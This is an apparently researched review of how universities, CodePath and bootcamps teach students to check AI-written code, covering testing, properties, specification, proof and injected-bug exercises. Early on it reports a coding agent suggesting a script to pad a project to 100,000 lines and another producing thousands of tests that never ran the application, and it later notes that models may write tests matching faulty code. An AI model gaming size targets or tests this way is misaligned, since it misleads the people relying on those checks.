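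Thirty-three students also answered a survey. They reported reading a median of 30% of the generated code before accepting it, and 45% had read no more than a fifth. One student said, "if it was working, I simply accepted it". Fifty-eight percent disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague, and 55% disagreed that they could change it without the agent. Only 36% believed that they could judge whether generated code was correct.

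Students who read more of the code reported knowing it better, but the correlation was moderate (0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match). In most pairs, the student who made more of the commits, or saved changes, felt more strongly that the code was theirs but did not report knowing it any better. Directing the agent seems to have made students feel that the code was theirs without giving them much understanding of it.

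The size target made all this worse. The median student spent eight hours on the assignment, and reading 100,000 lines in that time would mean reading more than three lines every second. Only three teams reached the target, and all three did it with generated code that their applications never used:

- One project had 137,733 lines, of which 742 belonged to the actual application. The student had asked the agent how to get to 100,000 lines, and the agent suggested a script to generate them.
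- Another team's agent produced 13,000 tests that checked only a copy of some sample data and never ran the application. Northwestern's coverage targets, for all their faults, would have exposed these tests immediately.
- In the third team, the agent warned that filler would be "artificial inflation". The students added it anyway. They also rewrote the project's history to make it look as though they had written specifications before the code, and the researchers found the original in the activity log of GitHub, the site that hosted the project.

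This was one assignment in one course, and requiring 100,000 lines in a week encourages students to cut corners. Pinto and colleagues accept that their target failed, and recommend setting targets for the number of features shown to meet their acceptance criteria. They also suggest that students write the first draft of each specification themselves, or record what they changed in the agent's draft and why. Students would then defend a few of the criteria aloud.

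The Latin American students knew they were supposed to specify and review, and the assignment required them to specify first, but many let the agent do it for them because nothing prevented it. Brown and Texas make this harder because other students review the work, and the tests or reviewers come from outside the pair.

### CodePath and Howard University

CodePath is an American nonprofit that runs free online courses for computing students. Its sponsors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Salesforce. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a partnership to make Claude and Claude Code central to CodePath's courses and give more than 20,000 students access to both. Anthropic makes these tools, so it gains future customers if students get used to them.

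CodePath's *Pathway* for summer 2026 had three levels, each lasting ten weeks with one two-hour class a week. The first level, a foundations course called AI110, required one earlier programming course and took four to six hours a week in total. The second was for students who already knew data structures and algorithms. In the third, students contributed to open-source projects. Applicants for all levels had to be current or recent computing students, and took a timed test on the basics of up to 90 minutes.

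CodePath promises to teach students to verify, criticise and improve AI-generated code, and the first project in its AI110 course fits that description. *AI110 AI Engineering (CodePath)* (JoshuaPina, 2026), a student's public record of the course, describes the project as repairing an AI-built application called Playlist Chaos, which sorts songs into playlists by mood. The open-source course may offer an even better check, because the maintainers of a real project have no reason to accept bad code from a student.

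More than 100 CodePath students used Claude Code on projects such as GitLab in autumn 2025. Anthropic reports that they found the work both valuable and challenging, but does not report how many of their changes the projects accepted, which would be a good measure of the course. One student said that Claude had been "instrumental" because she had little experience in the programming languages the project used. Her experience is encouraging for access to such projects, but she was also submitting code in languages she was only starting to learn to read.

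Howard University has made the CodePath course part of a degree, the first time students have been able to earn academic credit for it. Howard redesigned its Intro to Artificial Intelligence with CodePath and the Thurgood Marshall College Fund, which supports historically Black colleges, and announced the new version in January 2026. A Howard lecturer and a CodePath instructor teach it together. It covers topics from data structures to work with agents, and students finish with a project they can show to employers. Howard's launch announcement included no results and no information on how much of the grade would depend on checking code.

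### What commercial bootcamps now sell

Some of the newer courses at commercial bootcamps are for people who already have programming jobs. App Academy's *AI Engineering & Intelligent Agents Course* is part-time, lasts ten weeks and costs $2,995. It is for professionals worried about becoming obsolete, and its live sessions are held after office hours. Code Fellows' *AI 501* is for working programmers and their teams, and covers the limitations of AI coding tools and the risk of breaching software licences.

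Bootcamps also use "AI engineering" to mean either building products out of language models and agents or using AI tools. App Academy teaches students to build such products, as does Vets Who Code in the *AI Engineering* phase of its programme (weeks 9 to 14). Vets Who Code presents this as an advantage over bootcamps that only teach people to use AI tools. Someone who builds an AI system has to test it, but testing a chatbot's answers is different from reviewing a large change that an agent has made to a program.

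VDCI's *AI Software Engineering Bootcamp Online* is closer to the university electives. Its listed skills include turning product requirements into technical specifications, writing test suites, taking part in code review and identifying security threats. As with the CS1 syllabi, the list doesn't show how much of this work students do. Most of these skills would have fitted into a software engineering course before 2022.

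### How the two sectors compare

Universities give students more time. Carnegie Mellon's course takes about 12 hours a week, or roughly 170 hours over the semester. CodePath's foundations course takes 40 to 60 hours in total, and its later courses take 70 to 90 each.

Longer courses do not necessarily spend more time on checking. Going by the published schedules, testing, reviewing or auditing was the main activity in about 11 of Brown's 23 class meetings. At Carnegie Mellon, three of 25 meetings had testing in their titles, though students also had to judge the AI's code during the mob sessions and on their projects. CodePath and the bootcamps do not break down their hours this way, so outsiders cannot tell how much checking their students do.

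Entry requirements don't differ consistently by sector either. Brown's course and CodePath's foundations course both require about one earlier programming course, while Texas's course and CodePath's open-source course require students who can already find their way around complicated software. Carnegie Mellon's stated requirements are more open than those of CodePath, which tests its applicants. App Academy requires no experience with AI.

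Universities and other providers differ most clearly in the results they publish. Universities have mostly reported what students thought and did, including some unflattering findings. In advertising its *Applied AI Engineering Pathway*, CodePath lists a median first-year salary of $95,000 and a premium of $20,000 "over peers", but doesn't identify the graduates or the peers, or say how many graduates responded. The AI courses are so new that these figures probably come mostly from people who took CodePath's earlier courses. Even a well-documented salary figure wouldn't show whether the course had raised anyone's pay, because CodePath selects its students with a test and they volunteer for extra work. App Academy's advertising relies on market statistics, such as a 2.5-fold rise in job postings for AI engineers, which don't measure how its own students fared.

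CodePath and Anthropic have promised public research on how AI is changing coding education. In *Building in Public*, which introduces a group for sharing such research, CodePath concedes that decisions about AI in education are "running ahead of the evidence". The universities are also making these decisions ahead of the evidence. Brown has journals and transcripts, Northwestern has surveys, and Pinto and colleagues have detailed project histories, but none reports giving students faulty programs at the start and end of the course to see whether they got better at finding the faults.

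## How are testing, specification and proof taught for code the student did not write?

Courses built around coding agents usually teach several ways of checking code at once, so their results don't show which methods help. The methods find different faults and can be compared on one short function.

Suppose a student asks an AI model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes this in Python:

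```python
def median(numbers):
    n = len(numbers)
    return sorted(numbers)[n // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the element at position n//2, where n is the length of the list, // divides and rounds down, and positions count from 0. This gives the correct median for any list of odd length. For [7, 1, 5], the sorted list is [1, 5, 7], n//2 is 1, and the function returns 5. A list of even length has two middle elements, and the median is normally their average. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the student wanted 2.5, but the function returns 3.

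A current model would probably write such a familiar function correctly. The fault is still useful for teaching, because the code looks sensible and works on the examples many people would try first.

### Unit tests, and who writes them

Students can learn to list the kinds of input a program might receive before they choose test examples. For the median, the list might include odd and even lengths, repeated values, negative numbers and an empty list. A student who tries only [7, 1, 5] and a few similar lists will see every test pass. Testing [1, 2, 3, 4] reveals the fault if the student works out the correct answer, 2.5, without looking at what the function returns.

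If the model also writes the tests, perhaps nobody works out what the correct result should be. The model may write a test that expects the code's wrong result, and then every test passes although the student has checked nothing. In an exercise from introductory course slides at UT Austin, students look for a counterexample to the claim that a change is ready to accept if the agent's own tests pass.

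Some students don't even run the tests. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI help by recording the screens of 18 students at Vanderbilt University. One was TestCompass, a tutor the researchers built to comment on students' tests without writing any. After a student writes and runs some tests, TestCompass finds the parts of the program with lines that no test reached and passes them to a language model. For each gap, the model describes a behaviour to test, the action that triggers it and the result to expect. The student still has to turn this advice into a working test.

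The students all had less than a year's experience of unit testing. Each wrote tests for two Java programs, one that steers a Mars rover and one that scores a game of bowling. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to TestCompass and half to a general AI assistant of their choice, such as ChatGPT or Claude. One student in the TestCompass group used only a general assistant, so the final comparison was eight students against ten. The averages were:

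| | Rover: TestCompass | Rover: general AI | Bowling: TestCompass | Bowling: general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on writing, revising and reading tests | 72.6% | 31.8% | 59.1% | 22.9% |
| Students who ran the tests or looked at the results at least once | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 60% |
| Number of tests handed in | 12.0 | 28.3 | 17.9 | 27.6 |
| Requirements that the tests covered | 85.4% | 90.8% | 89.4% | 96.2% |
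| Deliberate faults that the tests detected | 79.2% | 84.9% | 80.8% | 91.5% |
| Tests that contained errors | 0% | 0.3% | 11.0% | 2.6% |

The students with general assistants covered more requirements than those with TestCompass and detected more of the deliberate faults in both programs. Fang and colleagues call the quality of the two groups' tests mostly comparable because few of the differences were statistically significant. This is generous to TestCompass, since a study of 18 people could easily miss a real difference.

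In the recordings, students using TestCompass spent most of their time on the tests, while students using general assistants spent 40% to 53% of their time consulting the AI. On the rover program, five of the ten students using general assistants never ran a test or looked at a result.

It is unclear whether the extra practice taught students anything. Students in both groups rated their knowledge of testing at an average of 3 out of 5 both before and after the 90-minute session. The study did not include a later test without AI, which would have shown whether the TestCompass students had become better testers. Students also rated TestCompass less helpful than the general assistants, at 3.3 out of 5 against 4.7. One TestCompass user asked for a clearer idea of what separates good unit tests from bad ones.

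TestCompass would probably miss the fault in the median function. It looks for lines that no test has run, and a single test on [7, 1, 5] runs every line, so the tutor would have nothing to suggest.

### Properties

In property-based testing, the student writes a general rule and the software generates inputs to test it. The idea goes back to QuickCheck, a testing library that Koen Claessen and John Hughes wrote for the programming language Haskell. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a property-based test as having a property that should be true for every input, a generator that supplies the inputs, and an oracle that decides whether each input passes.

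Changing the sign of every number in a list changes the sign of its median, a property written as median(−x) = −median(x). For [1, 2, 3, 4], the faulty function returns 3, so it should return −3 for the negated list. That list sorts to [−4, −3, −2, −1], and the function returns the element at position 2, which is −2, so it must be wrong. The student can find this error without knowing that the correct median is 2.5. They also don't need to think of trying a list of even length, because a generator that makes lists of many lengths will soon produce one.

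The method depends on the generator, though. If the generator makes only lists of odd length, the faulty function will always pass. *From Prose to Properties* points out that a run in which every case passes is evidence only about those cases.

The choice of property matters just as much. A function that always returns 0 satisfies the sign rule, and so does one that returns the average instead of the median. A student therefore needs several properties, and some plausible ones are wrong. For example, a student might write that the median must be one of the numbers in the list. The faulty function passes that test, but a correct function fails it, because the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2.5, which is not in the list. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) classes a test failure as a false alarm when it concerns a property the program was never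 specified to have.

To choose good properties for property-based testing, a student has to decide what the program should do, which is the same work as writing a specification. Wrenn, Nelson and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing*, argued that the method is therefore worth teaching as a bridge between ordinary testing and specification, and noted that few college courses taught it. Some now do. In a Princeton lecture, *From Properties to Tests*, Walker (2025) starts with a programmer writing unit tests for an addition function and asks how anyone knows when there are enough.

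Northeastern University has built a first-year course around specification, which *Teaching Software Specification (Experience Report)* (Moy and Patterson, 2025) describes. Students begin by turning logical formulas into functions and truth tables into sets of unit tests. In the next two weeks, they translate informal descriptions of a function into true-or-false expressions that relate its inputs to its outputs. Later they write a simplified memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, and state the rules it must never break.

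The students use a teaching language that Moy and Patterson designed by extending the one from the first programming course. A student can attach a contract (a rule that the language checks whenever the function runs) to a function. With one more line, the student can test the function on random inputs and get a small counterexample if the language finds one.

Even the instructors' examples can be incomplete. Their contract for a function that finds the longest string in a list requires the result to be at least as long as every string in the list, but does not require it to come from the list. A function that joined all the strings together would therefore satisfy the contract.

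Moy and Patterson interviewed students and concluded that the course had shown them why specification matters for building software. Interviews can't show how well the students write specifications.

### Properties as a language for instructing agents

Benjamin Pierce, a programming languages researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people should use properties to tell coding agents what to build. Most people instruct agents in ordinary language. Pierce (2026) argues in *Properties for the People* that its imprecision limits what they can express and makes it harder to improve the result step by step. A property is precise and a computer can run it, so both the person and the agent can see whether the program satisfies it. If it doesn't, the agent gets a specific failing input to work on. A property is also an ordinary function, so a programmer can write it without learning a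 logical notation.

Pierce cites industrial successes to show that this works on real software. In one, engineers turned a 3,000-page standard for car software into an executable specification and used it to find more than 200 faults. More than 100 of these were inconsistencies in the standard itself, so writing down the properties also exposed mistakes in the requirements.

He concedes that properties are hard to write, because they require abstract reasoning and don't suit every problem. A study of developers at the trading firm Jane Street suggests where teaching might start, since they mostly relied on a few patterns:

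- They compared the program with another version that should give the same results. For the median, this could be a trusted library function, and the comparison would fail on [1, 2, 3, 4].
- They checked that outputs were valid. The median must lie between the smallest and largest numbers in the list, but 3 passes this check.
- They did something and then undid it, such as compressing a file and decompressing it. The median has no such inverse.
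- They checked that two routes to a result agreed. The sign rule is of this kind, since the student can negate the list before taking the median or negate the answer afterwards.

Pierce's colleagues are trying out property-based testing in CIS 1200, a programming course at Penn. He welcomes AI tools that help people write properties, but says, "We do not want AI tools writing specifications all by themselves!" An agent working from a wrong definition of the median could write properties that match that definition, just as it could write matching unit tests.

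### What a prompt leaves undecided

The University of California, San Diego, taught a unit on this problem in its spring 2026 course on generative AI and programming. UCSD's *Getting Confidence in (Agentic) Code* (2026) separates two reasons for believing that a large program works. The first is social trust, which applies when someone reputable wrote the code, someone competent reviewed it, or it has run for decades without much change. The second is verification, in which the program passes a check against something simpler, such as a set of tests.

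In 2020 a million lines of code implied a great deal of human effort, which gave people some reason to trust the program. Agents can now produce as much code in days. The instructors conclude that confidence in such a system "rests on the quality of the verifier". They ask students which properties a system needs and which checking tools can establish each one. Unit tests can show that outputs are right for particular inputs, while a sound type system can show that a variable always holds the right kind of data. A type checker would confirm that the median function returns a number, but it would accept 3 even when 3 is the wrong median.

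The course's first assignment requires at least 50 labelled test examples, but the second does not specify how many are enough (UCSD, 2026). In the second, students build an application that extracts information from documents such as receipts, assemble a set of examples to evaluate it, and argue that their evaluation is adequate. An application may need less testing if users can easily correct its mistakes. Making this argument is good practice for testing the median function, where ten tests on odd-length lists do not show that the function works on even-length ones.

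Shriram Krishnamurthi, one of the instructors of Brown's Agentic Studio, is also considering how to rebuild the university's programming languages course. In *RFC*, his 2026 request for comments on the course, he imagines that AI generates all code. He writes that such courses have until now focused on programs written by people, with their particular strengths and weaknesses. An AI system follows the constraints in a prompt and is free to decide everything else, so the same prompt can produce a different program each time. For example, if a prompt asks for the median of a list with two middle elements, one program might average them and another might return the upper one.

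He treats this as separate from two other problems. He assigns working out what the request should be mostly to software engineering, and checking that the program meets it mostly to formal methods. He thinks it obvious that AI-written code greatly increases the burden on formal methods, which Brown already teaches in two courses. He still wants a programming languages course alongside them, because he thinks anyone who produces software should know something about what it is made of.

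Beginners in the experimental section at Brown University will encounter some of this earlier. They still learn to program by hand, and the instructors use the agent projects partly to give them better reasons to care about design and testing.

### Proof

A proof covers every input that the specification allows, so a weak generator is no longer a concern. One way to teach proof is with Dafny, a programming language that Microsoft Research developed. The student writes preconditions and postconditions next to the code, and Dafny's checker tries to prove that the code satisfies them. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that Amazon has used Dafny to verify the logic that controls access to its cloud services, and that Intel has used it for encryption libraries.

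For the median, a sensible precondition is that the list is not empty. The student might write the postcondition that at least half the elements are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller. The faulty function satisfies this postcondition, even though it sounds like a definition of the median. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the function returns 3. Three of the four elements are no larger than 3, and two are no smaller.

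The same argument works for any non-empty list. After sorting, the element at position n//2 and everything before it make up n//2 + 1 elements, which is more than half the list. That element and everything after it make up n − n//2 elements, which is at least half. The proof therefore succeeds, but the property it guarantees is not the one the student wanted.

The postcondition is too loose. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it allows any number from 2 to 3, inclusive. If the student adds that the result for an even-length list must be the average of the two middle elements, the function cannot be proved correct, because it does not return that average.

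*ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a website of the same name where people can try five proof assistants (programs that help write and check proofs) without installing anything. Its worked examples include a sorting program whose output must be in order and must contain the same elements as the input. A program that always returned an empty list would meet the first requirement. If a student left out the second, a proof checker couldn't point out the omission, because it has no information about what the user needed beyond the specification.

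Students also have to notice when a proof is unfinished. Proof assistants let users mark a missing step and carry on. ProofStudio's "Check" button accepts documents with such gaps, so a student could wrongly assume that an accepted proof is complete.

### Can students write correct specifications?

Two small experiments measured this in formal methods courses, both with AI models that are now out of date.

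The earlier study, *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025), took place at the University of Luxembourg in 2023 and 2024 with 16 undergraduates in their final term. They were learning the B-method, in which a specification describes a system's possible states, the operations that change them, and rules that must hold in every state. The students had up to two hours to write a specification from a plain English description of some software, and later did a similar task with ChatGPT. Two instructors marked the specifications, giving the most marks for how well the operations matched the requirements.

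ChatGPT did not make the students' specifications more correct, and students who trusted it less tended to write better ones. There was weak evidence that it helped them identify which operations a system needed, but not write those operations correctly. All the students did the unaided task first, so they had more practice when they used ChatGPT, which makes the lack of improvement stronger evidence that ChatGPT did not help with correctness.

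In 2025, 14 of the 16 master's students in a formal methods course at the University of Porto took part in an experiment with Dafny. Each student solved one problem with GPT-4.1 and one without it, in random order, with 30 minutes for each. For half of each problem, students were given the specification and had to write the code. For the other half, they were given a description in ordinary language and had to write both the specification and the code.

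Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, found that students averaged 17.39 out of 20 with a large language model and 9.36 without it. All of them passed with the model, but only five passed without it. With the model, they scored 19.52 on the parts that came with a specification and 15.26 on the parts where they had to produce one. In the latter, they scored about three points lower on the specification than on the code.

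These marks measure what a student and a model can do together. One student solved both halves of a problem by pasting the whole file into the model with the instruction "solve this". Another wrote no code in the unaided problem, scored 19 with the model, and still had little confidence in the result. Without the model, students averaged 8.82 out of 20 on the parts that required a specification, although they had been studying Dafny that term.

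Half the students said they trusted the model, and one explained that Dafny makes it easy to tell whether a suggestion is right. That is true of suggested code, because Dafny rejects code that doesn't meet the specification. But Dafny can't check whether a suggested specification is itself right, so it would approve the loose postcondition for the median if a student accepted it.

Carreira and colleagues recommend exercises in writing specifications, partly because ChatGPT was worse at this than at writing code. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, so teachers can't count on that weakness. A better reason for the exercises is that a person who can't write a specification will struggle to judge one.

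Neither study shows which parts of a specification students tend to leave out. *Automated, Targeted Testing of Property-Based Testing Predicates* (Nelson, Rivera and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier idea for finding out, which is to split a property into smaller independent ones and test the student's version against each. For the median, the parts could be that at least half the elements are no larger than the result, that at least half are no smaller, and that an even-length list gives the average of the middle two. A student whose check accepted 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] would have the first two parts right but be missing the third, which a teacher could then explain.

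### Are formal methods too hard to teach widely?

Teachers have good reason to doubt that most students can learn to write proofs. For two decades, Northeastern used proof software in the courses that preceded its specification course. In a paper on the first few years, its teachers reported that only 10–20% of students learned to use the software effectively. Later students used Lean, a newer proof assistant, mostly to prove simple facts about numbers and lists, and most told the instructors that the class was irrelevant to software development.

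Mathematics teachers have run into similar problems. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes proof assistants as rare in mathematics teaching, partly because students have to learn a formal language as well as the mathematics. Proofs are a lot of work for professional programmers too. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) cites CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Dafny automates much of this work, but its users often have to add hints that require logic most developers have never studied.

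Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models can now write much of a proof. He considers proofs an ideal job for them because a model's nonsense does no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

Events since then have mostly supported him. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude had produced in 11 days, working largely on its own. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties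 of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of those proofs at 180 million lines.

Northeastern also used a prover with excellent automation for many years and it did not help, which might seem to count against this reply. Moy and Patterson suggest that steering such a prover may be a more advanced skill than writing proofs by hand, because the user has to work out which intermediate facts to prove. But Claude found those facts itself in the Fermat proof, so the most difficult part of the old course is now the part that students can most easily hand over to AI.

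Writing the specification is still difficult. Nagashima notes that the proofs for the 123 libraries showed that the code would not crash, under stated assumptions about how it runs and limits on its inputs. The faulty median function would pass such a check because it returns a number for every non-empty list. Models can also draft specifications, as Kim (2026) observed in a keynote at PLDI, a major programming languages conference, but somebody then has to notice that the draft allows 3.

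Moy and Patterson had already made specification the main activity of their course for teaching reasons, cutting most of the proofs and leaving Lean for two optional weeks at the end. The Singapore white paper similarly proposes starting with preconditions and postconditions. A course like this would reach more students than one built on proofs, and it would suit a world where models write the proofs.

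Nobody has yet measured whether this kind of teaching works for AI-written code. Nagashima has proposed a study in which learners would inspect a specification, explain one step in a proof and fill in a missing one, while researchers record their errors and explanations. So far, one doctoral student has been using ProofStudio informally to learn Lean, and its use in classes is still under discussion.

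## Do exercises in finding AI mistakes teach students to find them?

Exercises like upside-down Tetris depend on the AI making mistakes, and current models make few on beginners' tasks. A student who reads one correct program after another may reasonably conclude that reading them is a waste of time.

Teachers who want students to practise therefore have to supply the errors. They can inject bugs, which means deliberately putting faults into correct code, or look for problems that the model still gets wrong. Researchers at the University of Auckland tried injected bugs with more than 900 beginners. A team at Purdue University searched for algorithm problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve.

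### What earlier research found about learning from mistakes

Education researchers were studying similar exercises before AI could write code, often in school mathematics. The teacher gives students a solution with a mistake in it, instead of the usual task of solving the problem themselves or studying a correct solution.

On average, these exercises help only a little. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared incorrect examples with correct examples or problem-solving. The average gain was 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. Students gained more when they had to explain the error or received an explanation of it.

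Students may also need time to benefit. *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of 208 middle school students learning decimals. One group had to identify, explain and correct a fictional student's errors, while the other solved similar problems and got feedback. The two groups did about equally well on a test immediately afterwards, but a week later the students who had corrected errors were ahead by 0.62 standard deviations. They were also less satisfied with the materials. Several of the new electives judge their exercises by student surveys, so they could drop ones that work.

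*The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples* (Durkin, 2009) found that 74 fourth- and fifth-grade students learned more from comparing an incorrect example with a correct one than from comparing two correct ones. In *Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (2024), students who studied both correct and incorrect examples did better than students who studied only one kind. However, students who solved problems and received corrective feedback did just as well as those who studied both.

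There is also some evidence against making students explain. The education site Learning and the Brain describes a meta-analysis of worked examples in mathematics in which prompting students to explain the examples reduced learning on average. But that analysis included correct examples, and students may gain little from explaining a solution that is already right and clear. The results from Alemdag and colleagues are more relevant here because they cover only incorrect examples.

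In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021) gave 128 students programs with syntax errors, logic errors, both or neither. Students found and corrected the syntax errors fairly accurately and learned more as a result. The worrying result for programming teachers is that students rarely detected the logic errors, and including these errors made no difference to what they learned.

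Compilers catch syntax errors, so the errors left for a person to find in AI-written code are mostly logic errors. If beginners can't find those, an exercise in only finding them will probably teach very little. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning* summarises a 2025 review of 40 studies by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer, who found that the benefits depend on the prompts and feedback students get, the complexity of the task, and how much students already know.

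### Injected bugs at Auckland

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tried injected bugs in a graded take-home lab for a CS1 course taught in C in the second semester of 2025. Students had to solve two of the five tasks for credit, and 917 of the 1,037 enrolled attempted at least one.

Each task worked like this:

1. The student read a description of a program and wrote a prompt asking for it.
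2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the program.
3. Before the student saw the program, the platform ran it on hidden tests.
4. If the program failed, the student received it unchanged. The researchers call this a natural bug.
5. If the program passed, the platform sent it back to the same model with instructions to add a realistic bug. The model wrote five faulty versions, and the student received the first one that compiled but failed the tests. If none did, the student received the correct program.
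6. The student ran the program, saw which test failed, and either edited the code or wrote a new prompt.

The platform tampered with every correct program it could, so students could rarely finish a task by prompting alone and had to repair some code themselves.

The model came up with 440 distinct faults across the five tasks. Here are two of them, each below the correct line that it replaced:

```c
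count++;
count += 2;

for (int i = size - 1; i >= 0; i--)
for (int i = size; i >= 0; i--)
```

The `count` lines come from a program that counts the negative numbers in a list. The faulty version counts each one twice, so for 3, −1 and −4 it returns 4 instead of 2. Any test that includes a negative number will expose the fault.

The loop comes from a program that finds the position of the last zero in a list. In C, as in Python, a list of five numbers has positions 0 to 4, but the faulty loop starts at position 5, just past the end. The program can return a wrong answer if the memory there happens to contain a zero, and may otherwise appear to work. A student could easily miss the fault when reading the code, or run the program several times without seeing it fail.

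Pădurean and colleagues analysed 2,636 sessions, each of which was one student's attempt at one task. The table shows what students did first in the sessions that began with a faulty program.

| | Natural bug | Injected bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45% | 68% |
| Wrote a new prompt first | 52% | 31% |
| Succeeded, whichever they did | 51% | 90% |
| Succeeded after editing | 63% | 92% |
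| Succeeded after a new prompt | 43% | 88% |

Students were more willing to edit code with an injected bug than code with a natural one, and their edits were smaller, with a median change of 4 characters compared with 24 for natural bugs. When students responded to a natural bug with another prompt, they often added missing details to the task or corrected the function's signature (its name and inputs).

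The 90% success rate overstates the students' skill at finding mistakes, partly because of how the researchers counted success after a new prompt. They counted a success if the model's next program, as it stood before the platform tampered with it, would have passed the tests. But the model had already written one correct program in that session and would probably write another if the student asked again. A student could therefore count as successful without having read any of the code.

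The 92% success rate for editing is better evidence. To count as successful, these students had to get the program working without another prompt. They ran their edited code only about 1.5 times on average, so most of them probably didn't fix it by trial and error. But the lab was homework, so a student could have asked another AI tool to find the bug.

The platform could inject a bug only after the model had solved the task, so natural bugs were more common on tasks that the model or the student found difficult. On a task about adding binary numbers, 93% of sessions began with a natural bug and only 4% with an injected one. The gap between 90% and 51% therefore doesn't mean that injected bugs are easier in themselves, and Pădurean and colleagues do not treat it as an effect of the type of bug.

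A bigger limitation of the study as evidence about checking is that students did not have to notice that a program was faulty. They still had to locate and repair the fault, which are useful skills. But the researchers warned them at the start of the lab that the model was likely to make mistakes, and a failed test then showed them that their particular program was wrong. More than nine in ten of the programs were faulty, so a student who assumed that every program was broken would nearly always have been right. Not having to notice the faults is probably also why beginners in Auckland managed to fix errors of logic when those in the experiment by Beege and colleagues rarely even detected them.

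The study had no comparison class without injected bugs and no later test, so it can't show that students learned anything. Pădurean and colleagues acknowledge this and propose experiments that turn the bugs on and off and test students before and after.

Students thought the exercise was useful. In a sample of 204 written comments, many mentioned practice in understanding and debugging code, and one student compared it to training for chess with puzzles. About 52% of questionnaire respondents said the bugs were easy to find and fix, and 64% said they understood their own code better than AI-generated code. Another student, however, concluded that AI models may deliberately give wrong answers to get users to send more prompts. Putting bugs in nearly every program may give students wrong ideas about how often, and why, AI makes mistakes.

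Pădurean and colleagues suggest that the platform could require evidence, such as a failing test or a short guess about where the fault is, before a student can ask for a new program. The older research supports this, since students in the Auckland lab had to fix the bug but never had to explain it.

### Judging ChatGPT's solutions at Purdue

The Purdue experiment did have a comparison group. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) describes the experiment, which ran in spring 2025 with 220 students in a third-year algorithms course. Each of the six homework assignments had three ordinary exercises, worth 30 points each and the same for everyone, and a much harder fourth worth 10 points.

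For the fourth exercise, about half the students solved the problem themselves. The others pasted it into a new ChatGPT-4o chat and graded the answer. They had to say whether the algorithm and its proof were correct, point to any bug, and argue whether it was minor (such as a calculation slip) or major (such as a missing step in the proof), but they did not have to produce a correct solution. The two halves swapped roles after the midterm. The researchers randomly assigned whole study groups so that students who worked together had the same version of the homework.

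The exercise depended on ChatGPT getting the problem wrong, so the researchers first tried each problem on ChatGPT-4o in several separate chats. They used only problems that it consistently answered incorrectly or incompletely.

One of these problems was to build the longest possible roller coaster from spare parts. Each part is a string of pluses and minuses, which stand for climbs and drops of one foot. The ride has to start and end on the ground and can never go below it. A correct algorithm first sorts the parts by how low each one dips, then fills in a table with one dimension for the part and one for the current height of the ride. ChatGPT's answers left out the sorting, and many used a table with only one of those dimensions.

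A small example shows why the sorting matters. Suppose the list of parts is `--+++`, `++` and `---`. A program that can use parts only in the listed order finds no valid ride. It can't start with `--+++`, which would go underground, and `++` followed by `---` ends underground. But in the order `++`, `--+++`, `---`, the parts make a valid ride of length 10. A student who finds an example like this has shown that the algorithm is wrong and has a good idea of how to fix it.

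The average scores were:

| | Students who graded AI solutions in that half of the course | Students who solved the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth exercise, homework 1–3 (of 10) | 5.97 | 5.85 |
| Midterm exam (of 101) | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| Midterm question similar to a homework problem (of 15) | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Fourth exercise, homework 4–6 (of 10) | 6.72 | 4.15 |
| Final exam (of 113) | 59.1 | 58.2 |
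| Final exam question similar to a homework problem (of 15) | 5.43 | 5.79 |

Students got higher homework marks when they graded AI solutions, mainly in the second half of the course, when the material was harder. Some of that difference may come from the marking, since the two versions of the exercise had different rubrics. The differences in exam results were not statistically significant.

This is mildly reassuring for a teacher who wants to replace some problem-solving with evaluation, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The exercise that differed was worth only a tenth of the homework marks. By the final exam, every student had graded three AI solutions and solved three problems, so comparing the two groups' overall results mostly shows whether the order mattered. The midterm gives a cleaner comparison, but its results are compatible with anything from a loss of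 4.8 points to a gain of 2.6 for the students who had graded AI solutions. The midterm question that resembled a homework problem was so hard that the median score in both groups was zero.

The exams also measured whether grading AI solutions had made students better at solving problems, but the experiment did not test whether it had made them better at judging solutions. Dickey and colleagues acknowledge that exam scores may not capture skills such as recognising a subtle flaw in a plausible answer.

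Most students (77%) said the modified homework had not changed how they studied, and the median rating of its helpfulness was neutral. Dickey and colleagues suggest asking students for more than a diagnosis, such as identifying the first invalid step, constructing a counterexample, and then correcting the algorithm and explaining why the new version works.

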